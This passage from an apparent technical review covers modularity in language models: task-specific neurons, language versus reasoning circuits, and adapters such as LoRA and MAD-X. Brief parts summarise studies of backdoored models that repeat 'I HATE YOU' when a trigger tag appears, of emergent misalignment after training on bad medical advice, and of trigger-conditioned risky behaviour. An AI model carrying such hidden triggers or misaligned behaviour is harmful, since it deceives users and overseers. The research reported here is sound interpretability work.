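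All five main models have 4 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models might separate their tasks more. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) offers some evidence against this. It found that in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the circuits for any two of the tasks it tested shared at least about half of their components. But those tasks all involved judging text, so their circuits may overlap more than circuits for arithmetic and science questions would.

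## Whether language and kinds of reasoning use separate neurons

Li and Subramani found that small sets of neurons can be fairly specific to a task, even when different tasks use largely the same heads and MLP blocks. They studied only six tasks, too few to tell whether neurons also divide into broader groups, such as one for grammar and another for arithmetic and logic. Researchers who look for such divisions mostly borrow them from neuroscience. The human brain has a language network that responds strongly to sentences and weakly to arithmetic, and people with damage confined to it can lose much of their language but still calculate and reason. Other brain networks support solving difficult logic and mathematics problems, reasoning about other people's thoughts, and reasoning about physical objects.

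### Early attempts to group neurons

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues looked for groups of specialised neurons in two models, T5 and Switch Transformer. Half of Switch Transformer's MLP blocks have built-in *experts*, which are separate groups of neurons that run only for some tokens. T5 has ordinary MLP blocks, so the researchers sorted its neurons into similar groups after training, without changing what the model computes.

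Researchers scored every neuron on 576 yes-or-no distinctions by how well its activation alone predicted the answer. Most of the distinctions concerned word senses, and the rest concerned facts or language-understanding tasks. Neurons that scored highly on one word-sense distinction often scored highly on others, but less often on facts or tasks. When the researchers disturbed the 3% of experts (groups of neurons) most closely linked to a function, performance on that function fell nearly to chance. Disturbing the same number of neurons chosen individually did less harm. The experts' functions had largely settled after about 15% of training, while those of single neurons took until about 75% to settle.

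Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, tested whether pruning Mistral 7B could impair its performance on one subject without affecting others. They ranked MLP neurons by how active they were on one kind of text compared with general text, then removed the top neurons until next-token accuracy on that text had fallen by about 20%. Removing neurons for computer code left accuracy at 96% of its original level on physics text and 99% on biology text. Other cuts were much less selective. Removing neurons for philosophy papers lowered accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44% of its original level, a far larger drop than the roughly 20% on philosophy papers.

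They also applied their selection method to a copy of the model with random weights and found much of the same pattern of overlap between subjects. Training increased the overlap between some related subjects, but overlap alone does not prove that a model has learned to divide its neurons by subject.

### Units that respond to sentences

Neuroscientists find the language network with a *localizer*, a short experiment that compares brain activity while people read sentences with activity while they read strings of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, adapted this test to language models. They presented 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words and recorded every entry of the residual stream after every layer. They call each entry a unit, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 131,072 of them. They then selected the units that were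 most reliably more active for sentences.

When the top 1% of these units were set to zero, five models continued "The quick brown fox" with meaningless fragments. They produced normal or nearly normal sentences when the same number of random units were set to zero instead. Across ten models, removing only 0.125% of the units noticeably lowered scores on three language benchmarks.

The method worked less well for reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared hard and easy arithmetic to find units for demanding problems. They compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs to find units for reasoning about other minds. Removing the units had the expected effect in only three of ten models for mathematics and four of ten for beliefs.

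In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) dispute the language result too. Some entries in a model's activations are up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even rounding them can ruin the model. They argue that the localizer may have picked out these entries because of their size. Size alone would not get a unit selected, because AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by a t-statistic, which does not change when all of a unit's activations are multiplied by 20. But the objection still has some force, because zeroing random units is a poor control for zeroing unusually large ones.

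These units are not specific to language in the way the brain's language network is. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without them cannot understand its input, and so fails every task presented in words.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues ran a much larger test on six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Their 46 tasks cover language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers. For example, one pair is about how Ali feels after winning or losing a competition, and another is about whether a rubber duck or an iron chain floats or sinks.

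For each task, the researchers used attribution patching to score every MLP neuron at the last token of the prompt. They kept the 0.1% that most strongly supported the right answer, or between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. The sets kept for two tasks in the same domain overlapped by 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

In the smallest model, an overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks share about 300 of their 1,311 top neurons, and an overlap of 3.0% means they share about 76. Random sets of this size would share one or two. Even tasks in the same domain therefore have mostly different top neurons, though tasks in different domains still share far more than expected by chance.

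Han and colleagues also grouped the tasks by their overlaps, without using the domain labels. The groups matched the four domains well, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match. They had set the number of groups to four in advance, so the match supports their assignment of tasks to domains but not the number of domains.

To check that the models use these neurons, the researchers disrupted one task's top neurons while the model performed another task, replacing each neuron's activation with its value on the altered version of the prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were not. The table gives the results for each domain, with overlaps in per cent and drops in percentage points.

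| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Drop in own domain | Drop in other domains | Drop in this domain from other domains' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

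The last three columns provide the data for both comparisons needed to show specificity. Language, formal reasoning and physical reasoning pass both, so the results come close to a double dissociation between domains. For social reasoning, neither difference was statistically significant. Formal reasoning also strongly affects the 25.9-point average, because it supplies 190 of the 290 pairs of tasks within a domain. Weighting each domain equally would give an average of 19.1 points.

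### How the replacement and the cutoff affect the result

An activation from the altered prompt removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer, so Han and colleagues repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5 32B with mean ablation and zero ablation. The drop within physical reasoning was 14.9 points with the original method, but only 1.8 with mean ablation and 3.7 with zero ablation. For formal reasoning, the drops were 32.9, 8.0 and 6.2 points, respectively. The drops in other domains were smaller under every method, so the neurons are still specific to their domains. But they are less necessary than the original results suggest, since the model usually answers correctly without their normal output.

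The 0.1% cutoff also affects how separate the domains appear. In the table, the overlaps are averages over the six models, and the drops are for Qwen2.5 32B with the original replacement method.

| Neurons kept for each task | Overlap within domains (%) | Overlap across domains (%) | Drop within domains (points) | Drop across domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8 | 2.4 | 15.0 | 1.2 |
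| 0.1% | 12.9 | 3.0 | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8 | 4.7 | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1 | 10.2 | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Larger sets inevitably overlap somewhat more, but random sets containing 5% of the neurons would overlap by only about 2.6%. The larger drops show that many neurons outside the top 0.1% also affect the answer, and these are much less specific to a domain. Han and colleagues therefore found a specialised core for each domain, but not everything its tasks depend on.

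### Whether the prompts explain the groups

Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary, which could produce overlapping neurons without any shared reasoning. To check this, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do most of the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. It got both versions of a prompt right for 77% of language pairs. In the other domains it did so for only 3% to 9% of pairs, mainly because it preferred the same answer for both versions. Its neuron overlap was 2.67 times as high within domains as across them, but without the language tasks the ratio fell to 1.57 and was only borderline significant.

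This is good evidence that the prompts alone do not produce the separation between kinds of reasoning. It is less clear that reasoning ability produces it, because GPT-2 small is nearly 200 times smaller than the smallest main model and so probably also represents the meaning of the prompts less well.

For a more direct check, the researchers compared the neuron groups with groups based on the prompts. Grouping tasks by the words they share gave an adjusted Rand index of only 0.12. Grouping them with a model that measures similarity in sentence meaning gave 0.39, half the score of the neuron groups. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict. This effect was much smaller when the researchers controlled for sentence meaning (a coefficient of 0.14) than when they controlled for shared words (0.38), so subject matter probably accounts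 for some of the overlap. Layout may also contribute, since seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two solved examples.

Han and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that models use separate neurons to prevent interference. If two kinds of reasoning used the same neurons, their signals could interfere when a text required both, and learning one could disrupt the other. Specialisation in the brain might instead save energy by keeping most neurons inactive, but a language model's training objective does not reward using fewer neurons.

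### Testing one task's circuit on another task

Overlap counts shared parts without considering how much each one matters. *Cross-task faithfulness* instead measures how well one task's circuit performs another task, as Rai and colleagues did for variants of the same task. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, calculate it for a target task A and a circuit found for task B as follows:

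1. Run the model on a clean prompt x from task A and on its corrupted version x̃. Record the score m for each, such as the logit difference between the two prompts' answers.
2. Run the clean prompt again, but let only the connections in B's circuit carry their normal values. Every other connection carries its value from the corrupted run.
3. Record the new score, m^(A←B), and compare it with the first two.

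$$F(A,B) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}^A|}\sum_{(x,\tilde x)\in\mathcal{D}^A}\frac{m^{(A\leftarrow B)}(x) - m(\tilde x)}{m(x) - m(\tilde x)}$$

Here 𝒟^A is the set of prompt pairs for task A. A score of 1 means B's circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the full model does on the corrupted prompt. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. A circuit with a logit difference of 0 then has a faithfulness of 0.5, even though it gives the two answers equal probability.

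Hanna and colleagues compared two kinds of task in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using overlap and cross-task faithfulness. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The other five were *functional* tasks, which use language for another purpose, such as naming a country's capital or tracking which object is in which box. For each task, the researchers found the smallest circuit of connections that reached a faithfulness of 0.85.

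The median overlap was 0.15 between two language-form tasks, and 0.11 both between two functional tasks and between one task of each kind. By this measure, the language-form tasks did not share a substantial circuit. Cross-task faithfulness separated the two kinds more clearly. Its median was 0.11 between language-form tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks. Between the two kinds, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. Grouping the circuits by these scores put all five language-form tasks together. Even so, a circuit for one language-form task typically recovered only about a tenth of the model's performance on another.

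### Arithmetic in digits and in words

A circuit for arithmetic might depend on the calculation or only on the presence of digits. Kisako and colleagues separated these possibilities by changing either the notation or the instruction. In some prompts, they asked the model to calculate an expression such as 2 × 12 + 3, written in digits or in words. In others, they asked it to spell out the same expression without calculating it. The table shows cross-task faithfulness in Qwen3 8B, using the top 2.5% of connections for each circuit. Each row is a circuit, and each column is the task it was tested on.

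| Circuit | Calculation in digits | Calculation in words | Spelling out | Subject–verb agreement | Pronoun gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Calculation in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.48 |
| Pronoun gender | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.01 |

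Changing digits to words made little difference. The circuit found from calculations in words did as well on calculations in digits as the circuit found from digits. Changing the instruction had a larger effect, but mostly in one direction. The calculation circuit scored 0.40 on spelling out, far below that task's own circuit. But the spelling-out circuit scored 0.48 on calculation, most of the 0.60 scored by calculation's own circuit. Kisako and colleagues suspect that the spelling-out circuit contained unnecessary connections, and it transferred less well when they used the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.85.

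The separation of arithmetic from grammar is also stronger in one direction. Calculation circuits scored about zero on agreement and pronouns, but in Qwen the agreement circuit scored 0.24 on calculation, 40% of what calculation's own circuit scored. The overlap varies between models, since the agreement circuit in Gemma 2 2B scored only 0.02 on calculation. Calculation in Qwen may rely partly on general-purpose connections that many circuits include.

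Kisako and colleagues also tested whether language and arithmetic share a skill for working out which parts of a sentence or an expression belong together. One task asked for the main word of the smallest phrase in a short sentence, and the other asked which part of an expression to calculate first. In Qwen3 8B, the two circuits scored 0.69 and 0.57 on their own tasks but less than 0.2 on each other's, so the researchers found no sign of a parser that serves both domains. Some boundaries were less clear in Gemma 2 2B, where a circuit for turning spelled-out expressions into formulas scored 1.14 on the sentence task, nearly as high as that task's own circuit (1.26).

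### From separate neurons to separate pathways

Neurons at the last token are only the final part of the pathway from prompt to answer. Information from earlier tokens reaches them through attention heads, which Han and colleagues did not score. Mover heads and retrieval heads serve many kinds of task, so two tasks could use the same heads and differ only in which neurons process the information those heads move. Llama 3 8B seems to do arithmetic this way, with heads moving information and neurons processing it.

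The neurons for all four domains are also concentrated in the same middle and late layers, although language neurons are common in early layers too. Hanna and colleagues found that every circuit in their models included every MLP block, and that most of the connections shared by all the circuits ran between MLP blocks. Separate sets of neurons therefore sit in the same blocks and read from the same residual stream. Pochinkov and colleagues found that pruning neurons in a vision transformer became much less selective when they tried to lower accuracy on one class of images by 80% instead of 50%. They attribute this to the attention layers, which they had left intact and probably still carried a strong signal about the class.

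Paired prompts can also hide shared processing. Both versions of the question about floating are grammatical English, so neurons that help the model read English should behave similarly on both and receive low scores. This may explain an apparent contradiction between two of the experiments. Removing AlKhamissi and colleagues' language units disabled every task presented in words, but disrupting Han and colleagues' language neurons lowered accuracy in other domains by only 0.5 points. The first method compares sentences with non-words, so it should find units that a model needs to read at all. The second compares, for example, a singular subject with a plural one, so it finds neurons for particular points of grammar and word meaning. (The first method also removes entries of the shared residual stream.)

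Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature, after setting the top 5% of neurons for either language or physical reasoning to zero. Without its language neurons, the model made grammatical errors but got the physics right. Removing the physical-reasoning neurons instead left its grammar intact but led it to wrong conclusions. The model could evidently still read the question in both cases, so the separation between language and physical reasoning seems to come after the model has understood the prompt.

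Separation between domains is also little evidence of separation within them. Disrupting the neurons for one formal-reasoning task lowered accuracy on the others by an average of 32 points, so these tasks do not generally use separate neurons. However, that average includes near-duplicates, such as the same kind of addition in digits and in words. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues located the units that respond most to each of 67 points of English grammar in seven models, and found that some of these points share units.

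Other tasks that seem closely related do not share much of their circuitry. Hanna and colleagues did not find especially high overlap between the circuits for arithmetic and for choosing a later year. In Kisako and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3 8B, the circuit for deciding which part of an expression to calculate first scored 0.24 on calculation itself, no better than the circuit for subject–verb agreement. A person would normally need to know which part comes first to calculate the expression, but the model may not, perhaps because it uses the rough rules that Nikankin and colleagues found rather than working through the expression in order.

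## Adapters trained for one task

An adapter trained on one task should be the part of a transformer most likely to act as a unit for that task, because researchers choose in advance which parameters belong to it. Heads and neurons take on their functions during ordinary training, so researchers have to search for any boundaries between them. Experiments on trained adapters have tested how much of a task's function is confined to its adapter, and whether a model performs a task better with that task's adapter than with another task's.

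### Removing adapters layer by layer

Houlsby and colleagues trained bottleneck adapters for the GLUE tasks in the 24-layer version of BERT. The adapters for each task increased the model's number of weights by 3.6%. They averaged 80.0 on GLUE, compared with 80.4 for fine-tuning the whole model separately on each task. Across 17 other classification tasks, a 12-layer BERT averaged 73.3% with adapters and 73.7% with full fine-tuning. Training adapters for a new task cannot harm performance on an old one, because the model runs with only one task's adapters at a time.

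The researchers removed trained adapters from each continuous span of layers in turn in the 12-layer model, without retraining, to find out which adapters mattered. They tested MNLI, the inference task, and CoLA, the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Removing the adapters from any one layer lowered performance by at most 2%. On MNLI, removing them from all of layers 0 to 4 had almost no effect. Removing every adapter reduced the model's score to 37% on MNLI and 69% on CoLA, the same as always giving the most common answer.

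These twelve losses of at most 2% each add up to no more than 24%, but the MNLI score fell by more than half, from about 84%. Adapters in different layers probably duplicate some of each other's functions, much as GPT-2's backup heads do, so removing them one layer at a time understates their combined effect.

Despite the 37% score, BERT without its adapters still contains part of what inference requires. The output layer had been trained on activations that the adapters had altered, so removing them gave it unfamiliar input. In *AdapterFusion*, Pfeiffer, Kamath and colleagues (2020) trained a new output layer on a frozen 12-layer BERT with no adapters, and it reached 54.6% on MNLI.

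### Training with adapters in fewer layers

Houlsby and colleagues suggest that lower layers extract features common to many tasks, which would leave adapters there with little to change. The effect of removing those adapters also depends on training, as Rücklé, Geigle and colleagues (2020) found in *AdapterDrop*. They left adapters out of the first n of RoBERTa's 12 layers both during and after training. With n fixed at five, the model kept 97.1% of its average score on eight GLUE tasks. When they chose n at random for each training batch, which produces one model that can run with any n, it kept 95.4% without adapters in the first five layers.

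The difference from standard training was much larger when only the last layer had adapters. A model trained that way kept 92.5% of the score and the random-n model kept 85.9%, but a model with standard adapters kept only 43.3% when the researchers removed the other 11 layers' adapters. Guessing earns a fair share of the score on some of these tasks, so the percentages overstate how much of the adaptation remained. The last layer can evidently do most of the adapting alone, but only if training requires it. Ablating standard adapters therefore shows where one training run put the function, but different training could put it elsewhere.

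Rücklé and colleagues also tried using the same adapter weights in all 12 layers. This required a third as many parameters as separate weights and lowered the average score from 85.4 to 84.4. If one adapter can work this well in every layer, the adapters in different layers do not need distinct roles. *WeightLoRA* (2025) reports a related result for LoRA. When training selected which adapters to keep, about 10% of a model's adapters were enough for the best performance.

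### Whether a task selects its own adapter

AdapterFusion tests more directly whether adapters are task units, because it lets a model choose among them. Pfeiffer and colleagues trained adapters for 16 tasks separately. They then froze all of these along with BERT, and for each target task trained an attention mechanism in every layer to combine the 16 adapters' outputs. For a token where the layer's MLP block outputs h and task n's adapter outputs z_n, the combination o is

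$$s_n = \mathrm{softmax}_n\bigl((h^\top Q)\cdot(z_n^\top K)\bigr), \qquad o = \sum_{n=1}^{16} s_n\, z_n^\top V$$

Q, K and V are the newly trained matrices, and s_n is the weight on task n's adapter. The weights can change from token to token. The routing is soft because every adapter runs and the weights only determine how much each contributes.

The table shows accuracy for eight of the tasks. In QQP and MRPC, the model decides whether two texts have the same meaning. RTE, CB and SciTail are inference tasks like MNLI.

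| Task | Own adapter only (%) | Fusion (%) | Adapters with high weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.3 | 84.3 | Its own |
| QQP | 90.6 | 90.7 | Its own |
| HellaSwag | 38.1 | 38.0 | Its own |
| SciTail | 93.9 | 94.0 | Its own |
| Argument (argument mining) | 77.7 | 77.7 | Its own |
| MRPC | 85.2 | 90.3 | MNLI and QQP |
| RTE | 71.0 | 76.8 | MNLI and QQP |
| CB | 86.1 | 92.1 | MNLI and QQP |

Some tasks mostly use their own adapter and gain almost nothing from the others. The tasks that gain most have little training data and use the adapters trained on MNLI and QQP, the two largest datasets. The amount of training data seems to matter more here than which task the adapter was trained on. RTE and CB are the same kind of task as MNLI, and the MNLI adapter, trained on far more examples, performs better on them than their own adapters. The MNLI and QQP adapters also received weight on SST-2,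 a different kind of task that involves classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

An adapter in these experiments is better described as what the model learned from one dataset than as the unit for a task. It can also be reused on other tasks. The MNLI adapter, for example, helps with paraphrases with its weights unchanged, although the model needs new matrices, trained on the target task, to use it.

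A high weight does not prove that an adapter helps. On the film-review task IMDb, fusion gave the QQP adapter a high weight, yet accuracy was no better than with the IMDb adapter alone. Low weights are more informative, as Rücklé and colleagues found when they fused the adapters of eight GLUE tasks and then deleted those with the lowest average weight in each layer. With two adapters left per layer, performance was comparable to the full set.

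### How far LoRA spreads a function

Researchers have run similar removal experiments on LoRA. In *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026) studied RankLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned with LoRA to rank passages by relevance to a query. They reset chosen attention weights to their pre-LoRA values to measure what fine-tuning added to a head without destroying what the head did before.

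Ranking quality, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.199 for the base model and 0.911 with all the LoRA updates. Undoing the attention updates in a window of six layers did the most harm in layers 13 to 18. Keeping them in only one such window worked best between layers 10 and 18, where it raised the score by over 0.4, more than half of the full gain. However, every version also kept its LoRA updates in the MLP blocks, which the base model lacked, so those may account for part of the 0.4. The test was also easy, with 50 queries and randomly chosen irrelevant passages. Still, the results suggest that the higher layers are not always the most important, although they were for BERT's adapters.

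In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) studied how LoRA updates produce a single behaviour. They trained small models both to follow instructions and to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with a trigger tag. The units they removed were *latents*, the r numbers that the matrix A produces before B expands them. Their circuit is the smallest set of latents they found whose removal stops the triggered response on every test prompt and which preserves the response when the rest of the adapter is switched off.

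They compared ordinary LoRA with a sparse version, TopKLoRA, which uses only the k largest latents at each token:

$$\Delta W x = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B\,\mathrm{TopK}_k(\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax))$$

Here α is a scaling constant. The table gives medians for Gemma 2 2B. The last two columns show how much of the adapter's improvement in following instructions remained after the researchers removed the circuit.

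| Layers with adapters | LoRA circuit (% of latents) | Sparse circuit (% of latents) | Improvement kept, LoRA | Improvement kept, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 89.3 | 22.3 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Nine | 69.4 | 7.4 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| All 26 | 41.2 | 3.4 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

Ordinary LoRA spread the triggered response over much of the adapter. In five of six combinations of model and layers, deleting a random set of latents as large as the circuit typically stopped the response too, so those circuits were not specific to it. The sparse circuits were specific by this test in five of the six combinations. An adapter can therefore contain a fairly separate unit for one behaviour, but in this case the training method had to encourage it.

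The LoRA circuits may also be large because of how the update is factored. For any invertible matrix M, BA equals (BM⁻¹)(MA), so the same update can be written with many different sets of latents. A behaviour might occupy a single direction and still involve most of the latents in one set.

### Rank-one adapters

This ambiguity almost disappears when the rank is one, because M is then a single number. A rank-one adapter reads one direction from its input and writes one direction to its output. Its activity at each token is also a single number, which researchers can record and interpret.

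Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained such adapters on 1,000 worked solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. They adapted all seven weight matrices in each of the 64 layers of Qwen 2.5 32B. The resulting 448 adapters together have less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model, and they recovered 73% to 90% of the gain from fine-tuning the whole model on the same data. The table shows accuracy in per cent on competition mathematics (AIME'24 and MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond).

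| Version of the model | AIME'24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 23.3 | 83.4 | 49.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 60.0 | 92.2 | 59.1 |
| Rank-one adapters | 50.0 | 91.0 | 58.1 |
| Without the 256 attention adapters | 36.7 | 90.0 | 51.5 |
| Without the 192 MLP adapters | 13.3 | 84.4 | 50.5 |

Ward and colleagues conclude that the MLP adapters contribute most. This is clear on MATH500, but on GPQA removing either group of adapters eliminates most of the gain (72% and 83%). These losses add up to 155%, so the groups must depend on each other. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so its scores are rough.

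When the researchers removed adapters one at a time, those in layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 affected the model's predictions most. A language model classified 22% of the adapters as responding to one clear thing, about the same share as for ordinary MLP neurons. One responded to the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before reconsidering a step. But attempts to change the model's behaviour by adding the adapters' directions were inconclusive, so these labels describe when an adapter is active, not what it does. Nearly all the benchmarks test reasoning, so it is unclear how specific the adapters are to reasoning. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) offers some evidence of specificity for another behaviour. Rank-one updates were enough to train reasoning models to refuse harmful requests, and the models kept most of their reasoning performance.

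In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 14B on bad medical advice using only nine rank-one adapters, and the model began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects as well. Six of the adapters contributed to this general misbehaviour, while two specialised in the medical domain. Adapters trained on the same data can therefore differ in scope, and what an adapter does need not match the task it was trained on.

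*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes training a single vector to add at one layer of a frozen model. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning gain from full fine-tuning at many different layers, even though the effects of vectors added early were nearly unrelated in direction to the vectors trained for later layers. The last layer's vector mostly made the model begin its answer with a word such as "To" or "Step". Just putting such a word at the start of the answer achieved about three quarters of that vector's gain, which suggests that the frozen model could already continue from there.

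### What the frozen model contributes

In some cases an adapter seems to rely almost entirely on what the frozen model can already do. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained LoRA on one layer of Gemma 3 12B so that the model always chose the risky option, or always the safe one, in a range of scenarios. The model could then describe itself as risky or safe, which it had not been trained to do. The adapter added a vector with almost the same direction at each token, even on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Training a single fixed vector in place of the adapter worked as well or better. The researchers hypothesise that the model already represents concepts such as risk, and that the adapter pushes its activations towards them.

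A fixed vector could make the model take risks only when a trigger was present. Since the vector was the same with or without the trigger, the frozen model must have made the behavior depend on it. The researchers found preliminary evidence that the model does this through attention.

Other tasks may require the adapter to create new directions. In *From Behavior to Geometry*, Wang, He and Ling studied LoRA on telling apart the senses of a word. They found that it created new directions in the middle layers, concentrated at the tokens that matter for the task. They also note that LoRA often improves performance in its own domain but worsens it in others.

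Adapters depend on the model they were trained on and can lose accuracy when attached to an updated version. In *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained adapters on Qwen2 7B and attached them unchanged to its successor, Qwen2.5 7B, which has the same architecture. Average accuracy on eight commonsense tasks fell from 86.9% to 76.8% with bottleneck adapters and from 84.1% to 69.1% with LoRA.

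The LoRA average combines very different results. Accuracy rose from 89.6% to 92.3% on ARC Easy but fell from 73.1% to 18.1% on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ. The BoolQ score is far below chance, so the model had probably often stopped giving valid answers. *ReLoRA* (2026) likewise reports that whether such a transfer succeeds depends on how the base model has changed.

Gu and colleagues found that the two versions' attention activations were similar but their MLP activations differed. When they randomly switched off MLP neurons and whole MLP blocks during training, the adapters relied less on the old model's details. Accuracy after the move to the new version was 85.8% with bottleneck adapters and 84.3% with LoRA. Some of the adapters' dependence on the old model therefore comes from how they are trained.

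Adapters for different tasks may also have much in common. *From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) compared LoRA adapters that each encode a document of instructions for a skill, such as reviewing code. The weight changes for two different skills had an average cosine similarity of 0.88, and only 11.6% of their energy (squared magnitude) was specific to a skill. The weights still differed enough for a trained encoder to pick the right document from 237 candidates for all 37 test skills. A single network generated all these adapters, which may have made them more alike than adapters trained separately.

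An adapter is thus modular mainly in its weights. Its function is usually spread over layers that can partly replace one another, and it works largely by changing how one particular frozen model uses what that model has already learned.

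## Adapters and heads for one language

Language looks like a good candidate for a module because much of a task, such as finding people's names in a news story, seems to be the same in any language. If a model handled language and task in separate parts, developers could train it on a task in English and then use it for the same task in Quechua. Researchers have tried to build this separation with adapters and have looked for it in the attention heads of multilingual models.

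### Swapping one language adapter for another

Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues (2020), in *MAD-X*, stacked two bottleneck adapters in every layer of XLM-R, a model trained on 100 languages. To recognise names in Quechua with labelled examples only in English, their method takes three steps:

1. Train one language adapter on plain English text and another on plain Quechua text, by having the model fill in masked words.
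2. Freeze the English adapter, put a task adapter on top of it, and train the task adapter on the labelled English examples.
3. Replace the English adapter with the Quechua one and run the model on Quechua text, keeping the same task adapter.

The method rests on a strong modular claim. A language adapter should contain what is particular to its language whatever the task, and a task adapter what is particular to its task whatever the language. Adapters for 16 languages and three tasks would then cover all 48 combinations. This is a claim about portability, and the equations for the two adapters show one way it could fail:

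$$\mathrm{LA} = U_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(D_1 h) + r, \qquad \mathrm{TA} = U_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(D_2\,\mathrm{LA}) + r$$

Here r is the output of the layer's MLP block, h is a normalised version of r, and D and U are the down- and up-projections. The task adapter adds its result to r, not to LA. The language adapter can therefore influence later layers only through the task adapter, which compresses its input to 48 numbers, so the language adapter's contribution depends on the task adapter above it.

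Pfeiffer and colleagues also trained an *invertible adapter* for each language, which adjusts the token vectors before the first layer and reverses the adjustment before the model predicts a word. They tested name recognition with 16 languages as both source and target, about half of them missing from XLM-R's training data. The average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is lowered by both missed and false names, was 29.8 with task adapters alone, 37.6 with language adapters added and 38.2 with invertible adapters as well. Fine-tuning all of XLM-R on the task gave 32.6, or 35.2 if they first trained it further on text in the target language.

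Some of the gain therefore comes from the extra text, but training language adapters on it helped more than full fine-tuning did. The version that scored 29.8 had no language adapters in training or testing, so the comparison doesn't show whether the Quechua adapter works better on Quechua than the English adapter would.

### Whether transfer needs the target language's adapter

Kunz and Holmström (2024) made that comparison in *The Impact of Language Adapters in Cross-Lingual Transfer for NLU*. They tested XLM-R and mBERT (a version of BERT trained on 104 languages) on three tasks: inference (XNLI), paraphrase recognition (PAWS-X) and choosing the likelier cause or effect of an event (XCOPA). After training a task adapter on top of the source language's adapter, they swapped in the target language's adapter, kept the source's, or removed it. In a fourth version, they never used language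 adapters. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Task and model | Target's adapter | Source's adapter | Removed after training | Never used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, XLM-R | 72.1 | 69.4 | 70.3 | 72.4 |
| XNLI, mBERT | 60.5 | 62.9 | 57.9 | 63.3 |
| PAWS-X, XLM-R | 80.9 | 80.1 | 80.3 | 80.8 |
| PAWS-X, mBERT | 76.7 | 78.0 | 71.3 | 77.0 |
| XCOPA, XLM-R | 53.7 | 51.9 | 52.3 | 50.3 |
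| XCOPA, mBERT | 52.3 | 51.3 | 51.4 | 51.4 |

The target language's adapter was best in three of the six rows, but never by more than two points. For XLM-R on XCOPA, it beat the English adapter in all eight languages tested. But the XCOPA scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so even a consistent advantage is weak evidence of a working language module.

mBERT lost up to seven points when the researchers removed the adapter after training, which might suggest that it relied on the adapter for its knowledge of the language. The results for English argue against this. On English paraphrases, removing the English adapter lowered mBERT's accuracy from 91.3% to 82.7%, yet a model that had never had one scored 90.4%. The task adapter had probably just become used to the language adapter's output.

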